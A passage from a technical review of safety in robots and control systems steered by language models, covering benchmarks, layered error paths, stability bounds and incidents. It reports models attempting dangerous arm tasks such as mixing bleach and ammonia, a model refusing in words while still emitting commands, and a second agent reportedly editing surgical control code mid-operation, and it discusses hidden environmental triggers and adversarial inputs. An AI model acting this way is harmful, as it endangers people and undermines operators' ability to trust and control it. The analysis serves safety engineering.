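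The formula also assumes that a repair removes the fault and adds no new ones. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and leave the rest alone, but retraining a language model to avoid one bad answer can change its answers to many other inputs, so neither assumption is reliable.

### Do task success and safety improve together?

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of embodied models, which act through a real or simulated body, still measure progress largely by task success. A growing number of tests now report safety separately. In these tests, task success and safety are weakly connected, except in models trained to improve both.

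*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on navigating a simulated city along 36 routes, each at three densities of traffic and pedestrians. The models reached the destination in 94.4% of episodes, but did so without a collision, hazard contact or traffic violation in only 0.7%. A team choosing a model by task success would have ranked Claude Sonnet 5 last, at 90.7%, although it had the fewest collisions and the highest rate of safe success, 3.7%.

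Much of the danger came from delay. In the hardest setting, when the simulator paused while a model was computing, there were 3.3 collisions per episode and 19.8% of episodes were safe successes. When the simulated city kept moving, there were 40.7 collisions per episode, 34.3 of them during the computation, and safe successes fell to 0.7%. Task success hardly changed, at 91.3% with the pause and 94.1% without it. Giving the models more time to reason raised task success slightly, to 94.8%, but also raised collisions to 62.0 per episode.

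These figures do not mean that 99.3% of journeys would have injured somebody. Most of the collisions were contacts that happened before the agent had begun its next move, and the simulator could count one long contact several times. Only a collision with a vehicle counted as unrecoverable. A safety rate that counts brushing against a pedestrian the same as being run over ignores severity, just as a success rate does.

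*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that weakness in a study of 24 vision-language-action policies. It adds limits on quantities such as contact force and the tilt of held objects to existing simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. A pass-or-fail check with a limit of 200 newtons treats contacts of 201 and 500 newtons alike. The paper's severity index instead rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at a severe level, here 400 newtons, and uses the worst violation in each episode.

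All fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% broke a safety limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. In the kitchens, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 81.9% of episodes and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 in 43.1%, but Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had a slightly lower safety rate, 50.1% compared with 52.0%. Of the nine policies tested in the kitchens, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes but the most severe violations, so ranking policies by how often they fail can give the opposite result from ranking them by how badly they fail.

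Success and safety were somewhat related. Failed episodes broke a limit 58% of the time, compared with 22% for successful ones. Among policies tested on the same set of tasks, the correlation between the success and safety rankings was 0.34, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Some limits may be too strict for the task. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode by every policy broke at least one limit.

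A low accident rate can also be a sign of incompetence. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine agent designs on 750 simulated household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. With GPT-4 as the language model, the most cautious design refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions, and most designs refused none. Some of them still completed few hazardous tasks, mainly because they planned badly. Replacing GPT-4 with any of three open models changed the average rate of refusal and deliberate failure by less than 3%, although the models differed much more on harmless tasks. If such an agent gets better at planning but no more cautious, it will complete more of the hazardous tasks.

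*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice dangers that arise during ordinary chores. Its 161 scenarios contain 388 risks, and the simulator checks that precautions are taken at the right moment, so wiping a dirty plate after putting an apple on it does not count. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% of all tasks safely. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 78.8% and 42.5%. Prompting the models to identify hazards before planning raised Gemini's safe completion rate to 52.5%. GPT-4o's stayed at 33.8%, while its overall completion rate fell to 53.8%. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o's safe completion rate rose to 67.5%, so many of its failures came from not recognising the risks.

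Recognising a risk in a written description is easier. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all identified the most likely injury in more than 90% of written scenarios. Another part of the benchmark stated a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and asked models to point to suitable objects in an image. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More reasoning helped on this test but not in RT-Safe, because a still image does not change while a model computes.

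ASIMOV-2.0 also tests whether models can identify something close to the point of no return, the last moment in a video at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. The cart at 8 m has only 1 second between a target of 18 m and its point of no return, so an error of half a second would use up half that time.

Newer models may do better on both measures. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest reasoning model for robots as the company's most capable and safest, and better at stopping when a person comes too close. The announcement gives no figures. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the company's feature for stopping work near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

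The clearest joint improvements came from training on safety directly. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on recorded journeys with rewards for progress and penalties for unsafe events. On maps it had not seen, success rose from 25% to 87.5%, and collisions per 100 m fell from 17.8 to 2.0. Fan and colleagues trained a robot policy on pairs of successful episodes in which only one was safe, a difference it could not have learned from success scores alone. Its safety rate rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

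Even a perfect safety score on these benchmarks would be far from enough to show that a policy meets the cart's target. Fan and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each policy on each set of tabletop tasks. If a policy had broken no limit in any of them, its true violation rate could still have been as high as 1.5% per episode, by the rule of three. Each episode also starts with an undamaged robot in a fresh scene, and *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that resetting a simulator does not demonstrate physical recovery.

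## How does a wrong or manipulated proposal become a constraint violation?

Benchmarks such as SafeVLA-Bench measure how often a policy breaks a limit. To prevent the next violation, an engineer also has to know where the error entered between the instruction and the motor, and why no check stopped it.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot that runs on a language model into four parts. A planning module interprets the request and breaks it into actions. A translation module turns the actions into commands the machine accepts, and the motors and grippers carry them out. A feedback loop returns the result to the planner.

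On the cart's track, the path might go like this. An operator types "bring the cart up to the loading mark". The model picks out the wrong mark in the camera image and returns a target of 11 m. A short program extracts the number from the text and passes it to the controller, which compares it with the cart's position many times a second:

remaining distance = target − measured position

When the cart is at 9 m, the remaining distance is 2 m, so the controller keeps driving forwards. The cart hits the barrier at 10 m, with 1 m still to go. Until then, the motor current was normal, the position sensor was accurate and the remaining distance was shrinking smoothly, as it does when a controller is working well. An alarm that watches for a faulty controller would have had nothing to detect.

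A good controller carries out a wrong goal accurately. A poor one that stopped 1.5 m short of every target would have left this cart undamaged at 9.5 m. Du and Chan's comparison of the model's error with a gust of wind does not hold when the error is in the target. The controller corrects for a gust by pushing the cart back towards its target, but it does nothing to correct a wrong target, because that is the point it pushes towards.

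The translation step catches some errors. If the model returns a sentence where the program requires a number, or calls a function the robot doesn't have, the command fails. Du and Chan separate such failures from plausible wrong answers. When a call to the model times out, the controller keeps the previous setting, but a plausible wrong answer replaces that setting, and the controller cannot distinguish it from a correct update.

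Even a machine with good safety checks can enforce only limits that someone has measured and programmed. The cart can brake for a barrier whose position it has stored. A coffee machine has no sensor for bleach, so it can't reject a cup containing bleach, even though any sensible safe set would exclude it.

### Wrong numbers, wrong objects and missing limits

Suppose a technician wants to dry plastic pellets at 175 °F (about 79 °C), and the model passes the number 175 to an oven controller that works in Celsius. The controller heats the oven to 175 °C and holds it there to within a degree, and the pellets melt together. The usual safeguard is a range check, which compares a setting with the equipment's minimum and maximum. If other jobs use the same oven at 200 °C, 175 °C passes the check. A rate limiter would only slow the heating. The check would need a separate range for each material to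 catch the error.

Suppose an operator asks the model to empty a rinse tank, and it opens the drain valve of the acid tank next to it. The valve exists, the model has permission to open it, and a position sensor confirms afterwards that it opened. These checks miss the mistake because they all concern the valve, and the model was wrong about which tank the operator meant. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, that robots get much worse at matching words to objects when something partly hides the object. According to Huang and colleagues, a robot may also respond differently to two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table".

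A proposal can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Suppose someone asks a robot to pick up a wine glass and adds that the glass is thin. The model returns the correct position and a command to close the gripper, but no force limit. The gripper defaults to its maximum of 40 newtons, but the glass breaks at 15. A filter that checks the force against that maximum does not detect the problem. Ma and colleagues describe this kind of failure as a loss of information between layers. The planner reduces a request to positions and costs, and the controller receives only a path to follow, without the reasons behind it, so it cannot determine that the glass is thin.

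A model can also cause a violation by loosening a limit, if the filter reads that limit from a setting the model can change. If the model raises the maximum force from 10 to 40 newtons, the filter then checks the model's command against a limit that the model itself set.

### Right commands at the wrong moment

A 100-litre tank contains 60 litres. The model is told to fill it to 90, and the inlet delivers 1 litre per second, so the model proposes opening the inlet for 30 seconds. The model takes 20 seconds to produce that answer, and in the meantime a worker who doesn't know about the request adds 20 litres by hand. The inlet then opens for 30 seconds, and 10 litres overflow. A check that uses the same level reading as the model would calculate 60 + 30 = 90 and approve the command.

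If the model had proposed a level of 90 litres instead of 30 seconds of flow, the controller would have measured the current level as 80 litres and closed the inlet after 10 seconds. A controller with up-to-date measurements can compensate for a good deal of delay if the model gives it a goal to reach, but not if the model gives it a fixed action to perform.

Even a goal can go out of date. A target of 8 m is correct for the cart until somebody leaves a pallet on the track at 7 m. If the next call to the model then times out, the controller keeps the old target and drives the cart into the pallet. Huang and colleagues make the same point about the command "move forward", which is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

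A wrong proposal can change the operating mode and so switch off the check that would have caught the error. Suppose a delivery drone is hovering 30 m above a lake, and the model selects "land" when it should have selected "return home". Landing is a permitted mode and the landing controller works correctly, so it lowers the drone into the water at 1 m per second. A minimum-altitude limit would normally stop this descent, but landing mode has to suspend that limit because no drone can land without going below it. The system lacks a condition for entering landing mode, such as solid ground underneath. Du and Chan include stability across mode changes triggered by a language model in their list of largely unanalysed questions.

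The hardest errors to find may be in plans whose steps are each acceptable on their own. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee. Pouring bleach and moving cups are ordinary household tasks, so a check that considers one step at a time, without tracking what is in the cup, would approve the whole plan.

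Checking the whole plan at once helps, but how much depends on the model. Altaweel and colleagues built a set of simulated household plans, some with harmful behaviour added, and asked six language models to judge each plan in a single pass. The models caught between 50.7% and 95.5% of the harmful plans. The three weakest models missed more harmful plans when ordinary steps separated the harmful steps. The team also ran one harmful plan on a real robot, which threw away a medicine container. To detect the problem, a checker has to track that the medicine is in the box the robot later puts in the bin.

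### How far the layering argument goes

Ma and colleagues argue that many failures of embodied AI come from how the layers interact rather than from a fault in any one layer. The language model searches for the goal that best matches the request, the planner for the most efficient path to that goal, and the controller for the motor commands that follow the path most closely. The machine can cause harm even when each layer meets its own objective.

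This describes the wine glass case well, and also the bleach case if we add the survey's point that safe actions can add up to an unsafe whole. It fits the oven and acid tank cases poorly, because there the model was wrong about a unit or an object. Improving the model's average accuracy would make such mistakes less common.

In the overflowing tank example, the model proposed 30 seconds, which was ideal for the level it had read, so its error, δ, was zero at that moment. By the time the inlet opened, the ideal setting was 10 seconds and δ had grown to 20 seconds. A team could therefore prove that its model never misreads a gauge or miscalculates and still flood the floor. A bound on δ protects the plant only if δ is measured against the ideal setting at the time the plant acts on the proposal.

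Checking a plan before execution is sometimes enough, although Ma and colleagues conclude that it is "fundamentally insufficient" because the same action can have different results in different states. Holding the oven at 175 °C ruins the pellets whatever its temperature was beforehand, so checking the setting against the recipe in advance would be enough. JPL could usefully check Perseverance's route in advance because boulders on Mars mostly stay where they are. The filling tank needs a later check that uses the level when the inlet opens and while it stays open.

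The survey also holds, correctly, that safety at the level of the controller cannot repair a mistake in the goal, but preventing harm doesn't always require that repair. A float switch that closes the inlet at 95 litres keeps the floor dry without correcting the model's mistake. The acid tank has no equivalent switch, because acid running through an open drain gives the same flow reading whether the operator wanted it or not. The survey's argument is strongest for harms like this, which depend on what a substance is or what a person meant, and weakest for harms that an engineer can specify as a level, a distance or a force.

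### When somebody causes the error

The errors described so far are unintentional. An attacker can aim for the same physical results, but past failures predict future ones less well when someone causes them deliberately.

An accidental error causes a violation only if it coincides with a vulnerable moment. Suppose the cart's model returns a dangerous target once in 1,000 decisions, and the cart is near enough to the barrier for it to matter 5% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the chance of an accident is 1 in 20,000 per decision. Now suppose an attacker can produce a dangerous target on one attempt in five and can also see the cart. If they wait until it is near the barrier, the chance per attempt is 1 in 5, which is 4,000 times higher. The model is the same in both cases, so a test on ordinary inputs would give the same score.

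The choice of input matters as much as the timing. An input that occurs once in a billion ordinary decisions can add at most one in a billion to the measured failure rate, even if the model fails on it every time. No practical test would find it by sampling. But an attacker who has found it can supply it at will, and the failure rate under attack is then close to 100%. Attackers may also respond to repairs by looking for another input that makes the model fail, whereas a natural hazard such as fog on a camera lens does not change because a developer has trained the model to cope with it.

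Du and Chan's probabilistic bound therefore does not protect against an attacker. A worst-case bound would, as long as the manipulated input stayed within the bound's stated assumptions. That is a good reason to prefer a worst-case bound for a machine that strangers can access, if anyone can obtain one.

An attacker can also choose the target. A random error in a building's control system will usually affect something unimportant, because most rooms are offices and few are vaccine stores, but an attacker who wants to do damage will choose the vaccine store.

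Whether a wrong proposal becomes a violation also depends on how many machines fail together. Suppose a warehouse has 50 carts on separate tracks, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous target at every decision, and one worker who can stop one cart by hand in time. If the errors are independent, the fleet produces about one dangerous target an hour, and two or more in the same round of decisions only about once every six months, which the worker can cope with. But if all 50 carts use the same model and someone shows them all the same misleading input, there may be 50 dangerous targets at once.

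Du and Chan raise this concern for networked systems, where a single compromised or mistaken configuration can misdirect many control loops at once. In a group of machines that exchange messages, one bad agent can also pass its errors to others before anyone detects it. Shared failures can also happen without an attacker, since a faulty model update could reach all 50 carts. But while engineers can sometimes check that accidental failures are independent, nobody should assume independence when someone is trying to defeat it.

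Manipulation can enter through the instructions, text or images in the surroundings, stored data such as documents and training examples, or the sensor readings. Safety depends on whether the check relies on the same input as the model. If somebody tampers with the cart's instructions, a filter that measures position and speed still brakes in time. But if somebody makes the position sensor read 3 m short, the model and the filter both have the wrong position, and the filter starts braking 3 m too late. A simple switch on the track, wired to the brake and placed far enough from the barrier, would still work.

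In their survey, Huang and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know about the system. Complete knowledge usually requires an insider or a leak. The most common attackers have no inside knowledge and can only talk to the robot as any user can. They are often the least effective because they rely on trial and error. The survey describes partial knowledge, such as knowing which model the robot uses, as a realistic and dangerous middle case.

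Manipulating a model into moving a robot is also harder than getting a chatbot to write something offensive, because the output has to be a valid series of commands for that particular machine. Huang and colleagues report that many attempts fail because the plan contains logical errors or calls functions that do not exist. This protection is likely to weaken as models get better at writing code. The survey also describes cases in which a model refuses a request in words but still outputs the commands for it. A check therefore has to examine the commands themselves, because the accompanying text may not match them.

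Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker can hide a trigger in the surroundings that no outside monitor could detect with a feasible amount of computing. If that is right, a system cannot rely on recognising every attack. It can still use a brake that acts at a fixed distance from the barrier, because the brake works the same way whether the target came from an attacker, a bug or a smudge on the lens.

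### Incidents, near misses and demonstrations

Physical harm that investigators have traced to a language model's output is hard to find in news coverage from 2025 and 2026. Ma and colleagues mention robots that damaged equipment or nearly injured people after misinterpreting instructions such as "clear the area", but give no dates or places. The fatal car crashes they mention in the same passage involved perception models that misclassified pedestrians or missed obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* mentions that malfunctions in sinus surgery rose more than twelvefold after the introduction of AI, but describes no case in which a language model moved an instrument.

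The scarcity of reports is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Few of these systems appear to be in regular use, since only four of the 66 heating and cooling studies were pilots. The cause of an accident would also be hard to establish, because the controller's records would show that it followed its target correctly. An investigator would also need the model's inputs and outputs, which might not have been kept.

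The mouse operation, in October 2026, came closer to an incident. Exin Therapeutics, a biotechnology startup, connected Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 to a motorised rig that injects gene therapy into the brain, and used it on a live mouse with epilepsy. According to NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*, the system lost its connection partway through, and the agent then tried to move the rig to 34 mm on an axis that reaches only 30 mm. A range check blocked the movement, and the agent refused to try again. The team reset the reference point and got the same result, and the agent refused a second time.

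The agent was right to stop. Somebody had moved the rig by hand during an earlier pause, so the controller's record of the needle's position was wrong. As with the overflowing tank, the calculation used a state that had since changed. The range check caught the error only because the mismatch was large enough to put the target beyond the end of the axis. A target of 29 mm would have passed the check, however far the needle was from its recorded position.

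Accounts of the repair differ. NDTV reported that the team corrected the code by hand. Infobae's *Un agente de IA eligió una terapia y la inyectó* (2026) notes that The Decoder also reported a repair by hand, whereas Wired reported that a second agent changed the code and that nobody had told it surgery was under way. If Wired is right, an agent edited the software controlling a needle during an operation without the information it needed to recognize the danger.

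A veterinarian opened the skull, approved every irreversible step and held a button that cut the power to all the motors. But stopping is not always safe once a procedure has begun. Tom's Hardware quotes an older model, Claude Opus 5, which declined to operate because something might cut it off "with a needle somewhere in the brain". The operation took a little over an hour instead of the usual 45 minutes. The mouse recovered well, but it is not yet known whether it has fewer seizures.

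Demonstrations are much easier to find, but they show only what a model will do when somebody sets up a test. TecnoAndroid's *Agente IA opera il cervello di un topo, ma Claude si rifiuta* mentions engineers who put ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in charge of a car and sent it to collect a hamburger order, which only one of the three managed to do.

Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports a larger test from September 2026. Robocurve, a company that tests robots, gave three models control of a pair of real robot arms and asked them, without trickery, to do dangerous things. One task was to put a screwdriver into a toaster, and another was to pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into the same cup. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll. On the other four tasks, Fable and GPT-6 Astra together attempted the task in 158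 of 160 trials.

Of the three models, Fable completed 34 of its 80 attempts, Astra 60 of 97, and MolmoAct2 6 of 71. In 25 of the 300 trials, the arm overheated and ended the trial. The results also show a limit to defining error as the distance from an ideal setting. If "ideal" means what the user asked for, a model that puts the screwdriver into the toaster exactly as asked has an error of zero.

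## When does a bound on the model's error keep the physical system within its limits?

Even if everyone agrees on the ideal setting and someone has shown that the model's error, δ, never exceeds ε, the cart might still hit the barrier, because a limit on the error in its target does not by itself limit its position. Du and Chan connect the two through input-to-state stability, a standard concept in control theory.

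A system is input-to-state stable if its distance from the desired state never exceeds the sum of two amounts. One depends on where the system started and fades to nothing over time. The other depends on the largest disturbance so far. As a formula:

distance at time t ≤ F(starting distance, t) + G(largest disturbance so far)

F shrinks towards zero as time passes. G, the gain, is zero without a disturbance and grows with the size of the disturbance. An undisturbed system therefore returns to the desired state, and a small disturbance that never stops can hold it only a limited distance away. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) gives an explicit version for a linear control loop, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect:

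distance at time t ≤ m × e^(−λt) × starting distance + (m/λ) × largest disturbance

Here λ is the rate at which the system recovers. The constant m, which is at least 1, allows for a system that moves further away before it comes back.

Du and Chan reach the plant's state in three steps. They start with a limit on the model's error, |δ| ≤ ε. They then assume that the controller is Lipschitz in its settings, which means that some constant L satisfies

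change in command ≤ L × change in setting

for every pair of settings. A controller that drives full speed forwards when the target is ahead and full speed backwards when it is behind has no such L, because moving the target by a centimetre can reverse the motor. With a Lipschitz controller, the error in the command is at most L × ε. Finally, if the system with ideal settings is input-to-state stable, its distance from the desired state is eventually at most G(L × ε), apart from a remainder that fades away.

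Du and Chan describe this argument as "a design template, not a theorem". Anyone who uses it has to supply the missing assumptions about the controller, the size of the errors and the timing of calls to the model.

### The template applied to the cart

The arithmetic is easiest with a simplified cart that can change speed instantly. Its controller sets the speed in proportion to the remaining distance:

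speed = 0.5 × (target − position)

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. The cart starts at 8 m, which is also the correct target, and the barrier is at 10 m. Moving the target by 1 m changes the speed by 0.5 m/s wherever the cart is, so L is 0.5. The cart recovers at a rate λ of 0.5 per second without swinging outwards first, so m is 1 and the gain is 1/0.5, or 2. Multiplying L by the gain gives 1, so each metre of error in the target can move the cart by at most one metre.

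If the error never exceeds 2 m, the cart never passes 10 m. This holds even if the model always errs by the full 2 m towards the barrier, because the cart slows down as it approaches its target. In that case, it would be at 9.99 m after 10 seconds.

Now suppose that the model overshoots by 10 m once and sends a target of 18 m. The cart's position after t seconds is

8 + 10 × (1 − e^(−0.5t))

which reaches 10 m after about 0.45 seconds. The next target is due after 2 seconds, so a correct one would arrive too late.

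A faster controller would not protect the cart from a wrong target. Doubling the rate to 1 per second would halve how far a steady wind could push the cart, but it would also double L, so a wrong target would still move the cart by up to a metre for each metre of error. The cart would also reach the barrier sooner, in 0.22 seconds instead of 0.45.

More frequent targets help if the errors are isolated. The original cart covers 63% of the distance to a wrong target in 2 seconds, so it can survive a single overshoot of up to 3.16 m if the next target is correct. If targets arrived every 0.2 seconds, a single 10 m overshoot would move the cart less than a metre. A collision would take three such overshoots in a row, which glare on the camera could easily cause.

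A small mean error guarantees neither outcome. Model B from the earlier comparison sends this 18 m target once in 1,000 decisions, while Model A, which has a far larger mean error, never moves the cart past 9.5 m.

The mean error puts only a weak limit on how often large errors occur. By Markov's inequality, if errors average 1 cm in size, at most 1 in 200 can be 2 m or larger, since more than that would push the average above 1 cm. That still allows nine such errors an hour. If the team relied on the mean alone, it would need a mean error of about 1.3 nanometres to guarantee a 99% chance of a year without an error of 2 m or larger.

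### Stable but not safe

Input-to-state stability limits how far the plant strays from the desired state, but it does not depend on where the barrier is. If the barrier were at 9 m, the simplified cart would be just as stable, but a lasting error of 2 m would drive it into the barrier. The template keeps the plant within its limits only if the distance it allows is smaller than the safety margin, which is the distance between the desired state and the nearest limit.

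Momentum increases the required margin. Suppose a heavier cart overshoots every change of target by a sixth before settling. A target that is 1.8 m too far would send it to 10.1 m before it came to rest at 9.8 m. A test that checked only the cart's final position would miss the collision.

Engineers often create a margin by planning within limits tighter than the real ones. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) does this for a controller that saves time by reusing an action computed earlier for a nearby state. The stored actions respect the tighter limits, so a small difference between the stored and actual states does not break the real limits. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026) handles the mismatch between a simple model used for planning and the more complicated machine that follows the plan. It calculates how far the machine can stray from the plan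 and keeps the plan at least that far from every obstacle.

A margin for the cart would have to cover the model's error, the controller's overshoot and any error in the position sensor. Each extra metre of margin shortens the usable track. If the ideal target were 7 m instead of 8 m, the simplified cart could tolerate errors of 3 m, but it would always stop a metre short of the loading mark. To withstand a single 10 m overshoot lasting 2 seconds, it would need a margin of 6.3 m and could never go further than 3.7 m.

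The formula can also reject a system that is safe. If the simplified cart starts at 9 m and the error is at most 2 m, adding the two terms gives an upper bound of 11 m on the starting position. But the cart cannot pass 10 m, because it always moves towards a target no further than that.

Some proofs establish stability and safety together. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) designs a controller for a machine whose physics is only partly known. It proves that the machine stays inside a chosen safe set and that the effect of different starting points fades. The proof requires a bound on the learned physics model's error throughout that set.

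### When the limit holds only most of the time

The standard theorem uses the largest disturbance so far, but Du and Chan assume only that the error at each decision exceeds ε with probability at most β(ε). A single error above ε breaks the theorem's assumption, so the relevant probability is that of at least one such error during the whole period of use.

The union bound gives an upper limit on that chance. It uses the fact that the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities:

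P(at least one error above ε in N decisions) ≤ N × β(ε)

The cart's model makes 1,800 decisions an hour, or about 15.8 million a year. For errors above 2 m, the limits are:

| Chance per decision | One hour | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | no useful limit | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| 1 in a million | 0.18% | 4.3% | no useful limit |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00018% | 0.0043% | 1.6% |

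"No useful limit" means that the sum is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the probability. To get the yearly figure down to 1%, β(2 m) would have to be about 6 in 10 billion, nearly the same as the value required when multiplying survival probabilities.

The union bound holds even if the errors are related, but it can overstate the risk when they come in clusters. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is bad, but the bad decisions always come in runs of 100, perhaps because the sun shines into the camera for a few minutes. The chance that a run begins in a given hour is then about 1.8%, while the union bound gives 180%. However, β has to be correct for every decision in use. The model's targets move the cart, which changes the next camera image, so one mistake can lead to images that the team never tested.

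Du and Chan allow for a weaker "stochastic" form of stability, which can tolerate rare large errors, but irreversibility matters most for these errors. Without a barrier, the cart with the 18 m target would reach 14.3 m before a correct target arrived, and 13 seconds later it would be back within a centimetre of the loading mark. Under a stability analysis, that would count as a recovery. With a barrier at 10 m, the cart would crash and be unable to make the return journey that the formula describes.

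The proof in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* also relies on a probabilistic limit, but its guarantee does not weaken with every decision. The guarantee holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance that one limit on the learned physics model is wrong and n is the number of limits that must hold together. Because the physics does not change between decisions, correct limits remain correct for later decisions. A language model's output varies from call to call, so each decision brings a new chance of a large error.

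### Errors that have no useful size

The Lipschitz step works for the cart because its setting is a distance. Operating modes have no distance between them, and numbering them does not create one. If a drone's modes are 1 for "land", 2 for "hover" and 3 for "return home", landing is numerically closer to hovering than to returning home, but reordering the list would change that without changing the drone.

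One alternative is to count a correct choice as an error of 0 and any wrong choice as an error of 1. The Lipschitz inequality then holds for any drone with limited motor power, if L is the largest difference between the commands of any two modes. But the model meets an ε below 1 only if it never chooses the wrong mode, and an ε of 1 allows any mistake. With an ε of 1, the limit on the drone's state has to allow for the worst mode, which may land the drone in a lake. The same applies to a model that opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant. Engineers cannot rely on the mistake being small, but they can still estimate the chance of a wrong choice and add it up over many decisions.

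A wrong gain is a numerical error, but it causes a different problem. If the model changes the cart's rate from 0.5 to 0.7, the command changes by 0.2 times the remaining distance. This change grows with distance, so no single L covers every position on an unlimited track. If the model sets the rate to −0.1, the cart moves away from its target. A cart half a metre past the loading mark would hit the barrier after 14 seconds. The template treats the model's error as a push on a stable system, but a negative rate makes the system itself unstable.

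### Delay and repeated switching

A setting that was correct when the model read its inputs can go out of date, as with the overflowing tank, and the resulting error uses up the margin. If the loading mark were on a trolley moving away from the barrier at 0.5 m/s, a target that took 2 seconds to compute and stayed in use for 2 more would by then be 2 m too close to the barrier.

Delay can also make a stable system unstable. If the simplified cart's controller used position readings more than about 3.1 seconds old, the cart would swing back and forth past its target, further each time, even when the target is correct. The usual arrangement avoids this because the fast controller reads the position itself. The same problem can occur if the language model sets the speed directly from old measurements.

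Switching between modes can have a similar effect, even if each mode is stable on its own. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026), every mode has a score for how far the system is from rest. While a mode is active, its score shrinks at a rate of at least γ. A switch can multiply the score by up to ν, because the new mode measures distance differently. The system settles if the scores shrink enough between switches to make up for these jumps. Eslami and Yu also assume that delay reduces the rate of shrinkage in proportion to its length, with a constant b, which gives the condition

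average time between switches > ln ν ÷ (γ − b × delay)

Suppose ν is 2, γ is 0.5 per second and b is 0.1. Without delay, switches must be more than 1.4 seconds apart on average, so a model that switches modes every 2 seconds meets the condition. With a 2-second delay, the minimum rises to 2.3 seconds, and the same model no longer meets the condition. With a delay of 5 seconds or more, no switching rate satisfies it. As with the cart that started at 9 m, failing the condition does not prove that the system is unstable.

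Changes to gains, goals and the structure of the controller reduce γ or raise the required time in the same way, so Eslami and Yu describe a shared "stability budget". A team that approves each kind of change separately could exceed the budget. If several AI agents control different parts, perhaps none of them can check the total alone.

Their theorems also assume that every mode would bring the system to rest at the same point. Cinto, Vallarella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* that if the modes have different resting points, engineers can generally guarantee only that the system stays in a region around the desired point. That region then has to fit inside the safe set.

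One way to prevent rapid switching is to require a minimum time in each mode. In *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, de Priester and Sanfelice (2025) use a timer to stop small measurement errors from causing rapid switching between learned policies. In *Input-to-State Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Unknown Switched Nonlinear Systems within Compact Sets*, Dey, Basu and Jagtap (2026) derive conditions on this minimum time that guarantee both safety and input-to-state stability.

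A timer can also delay the correction of a mistake. If the drone that began landing on a lake had to stay in each mode for at least 10 seconds, it would lose 10 m of height before it could climb again. Limits on switching also do not ensure that the model chooses the right mode, since a model that chooses "land" once and never switches again satisfies all of them. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their framework does not model errors of interpretation, and that the constants in their conditions may be hard to determine for a language model.

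### Proofs with a language model in the loop

Du and Chan found almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) likewise describes earlier language-model robots as relying on testing or on checks after the model produces its output. A few papers from 2025 and 2026 contain proofs or stability analyses, but they either guarantee something other than safety or depend on restricting what the model can do.

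*InstructMPC* (Wu, Ai and Li, 2025) uses a language model to forecast disturbances from text such as news or event schedules. A model predictive controller uses the forecasts to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The system adjusts the language model's parameters as the true disturbances become known. Wu and colleagues prove that over T steps the total extra cost, compared with the best fixed parameters in hindsight, grows no faster than about √(T log T), so the average extra cost per step approaches zero.

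This result concerns average performance. The controller's planning problem contains no limits on the plant's state, so the theorem would not rule out a collision. It also assumes a linear plant, bounded disturbances and a forecasting model whose output is a linear function of its parameters plus a constant. Wu and colleagues offer this model as an approximation to real networks. The design does limit forecast error, because each forecast is a weighted average of recorded disturbances. If none of these exceeds the assumed maximum, the forecast can be wrong by at most twice that maximum, however poorly the recordings are weighted.

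In *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a language model designs a correction that engineers add to an existing controller. In tests on a soft robot arm and a humanoid robot, the corrected controllers outperformed traditional adaptive ones. The stability analysis is much weaker than the experiments. It assumes limits on the unknown parts of the plant and shows that the error shrinks only where a weighted sum of the position and velocity errors is larger than about 15 in the units of the example. The calculation also sets the strength of the control input to 1, although in the example system it varies between 0 and 4, and the correction has no effect when it is 0.

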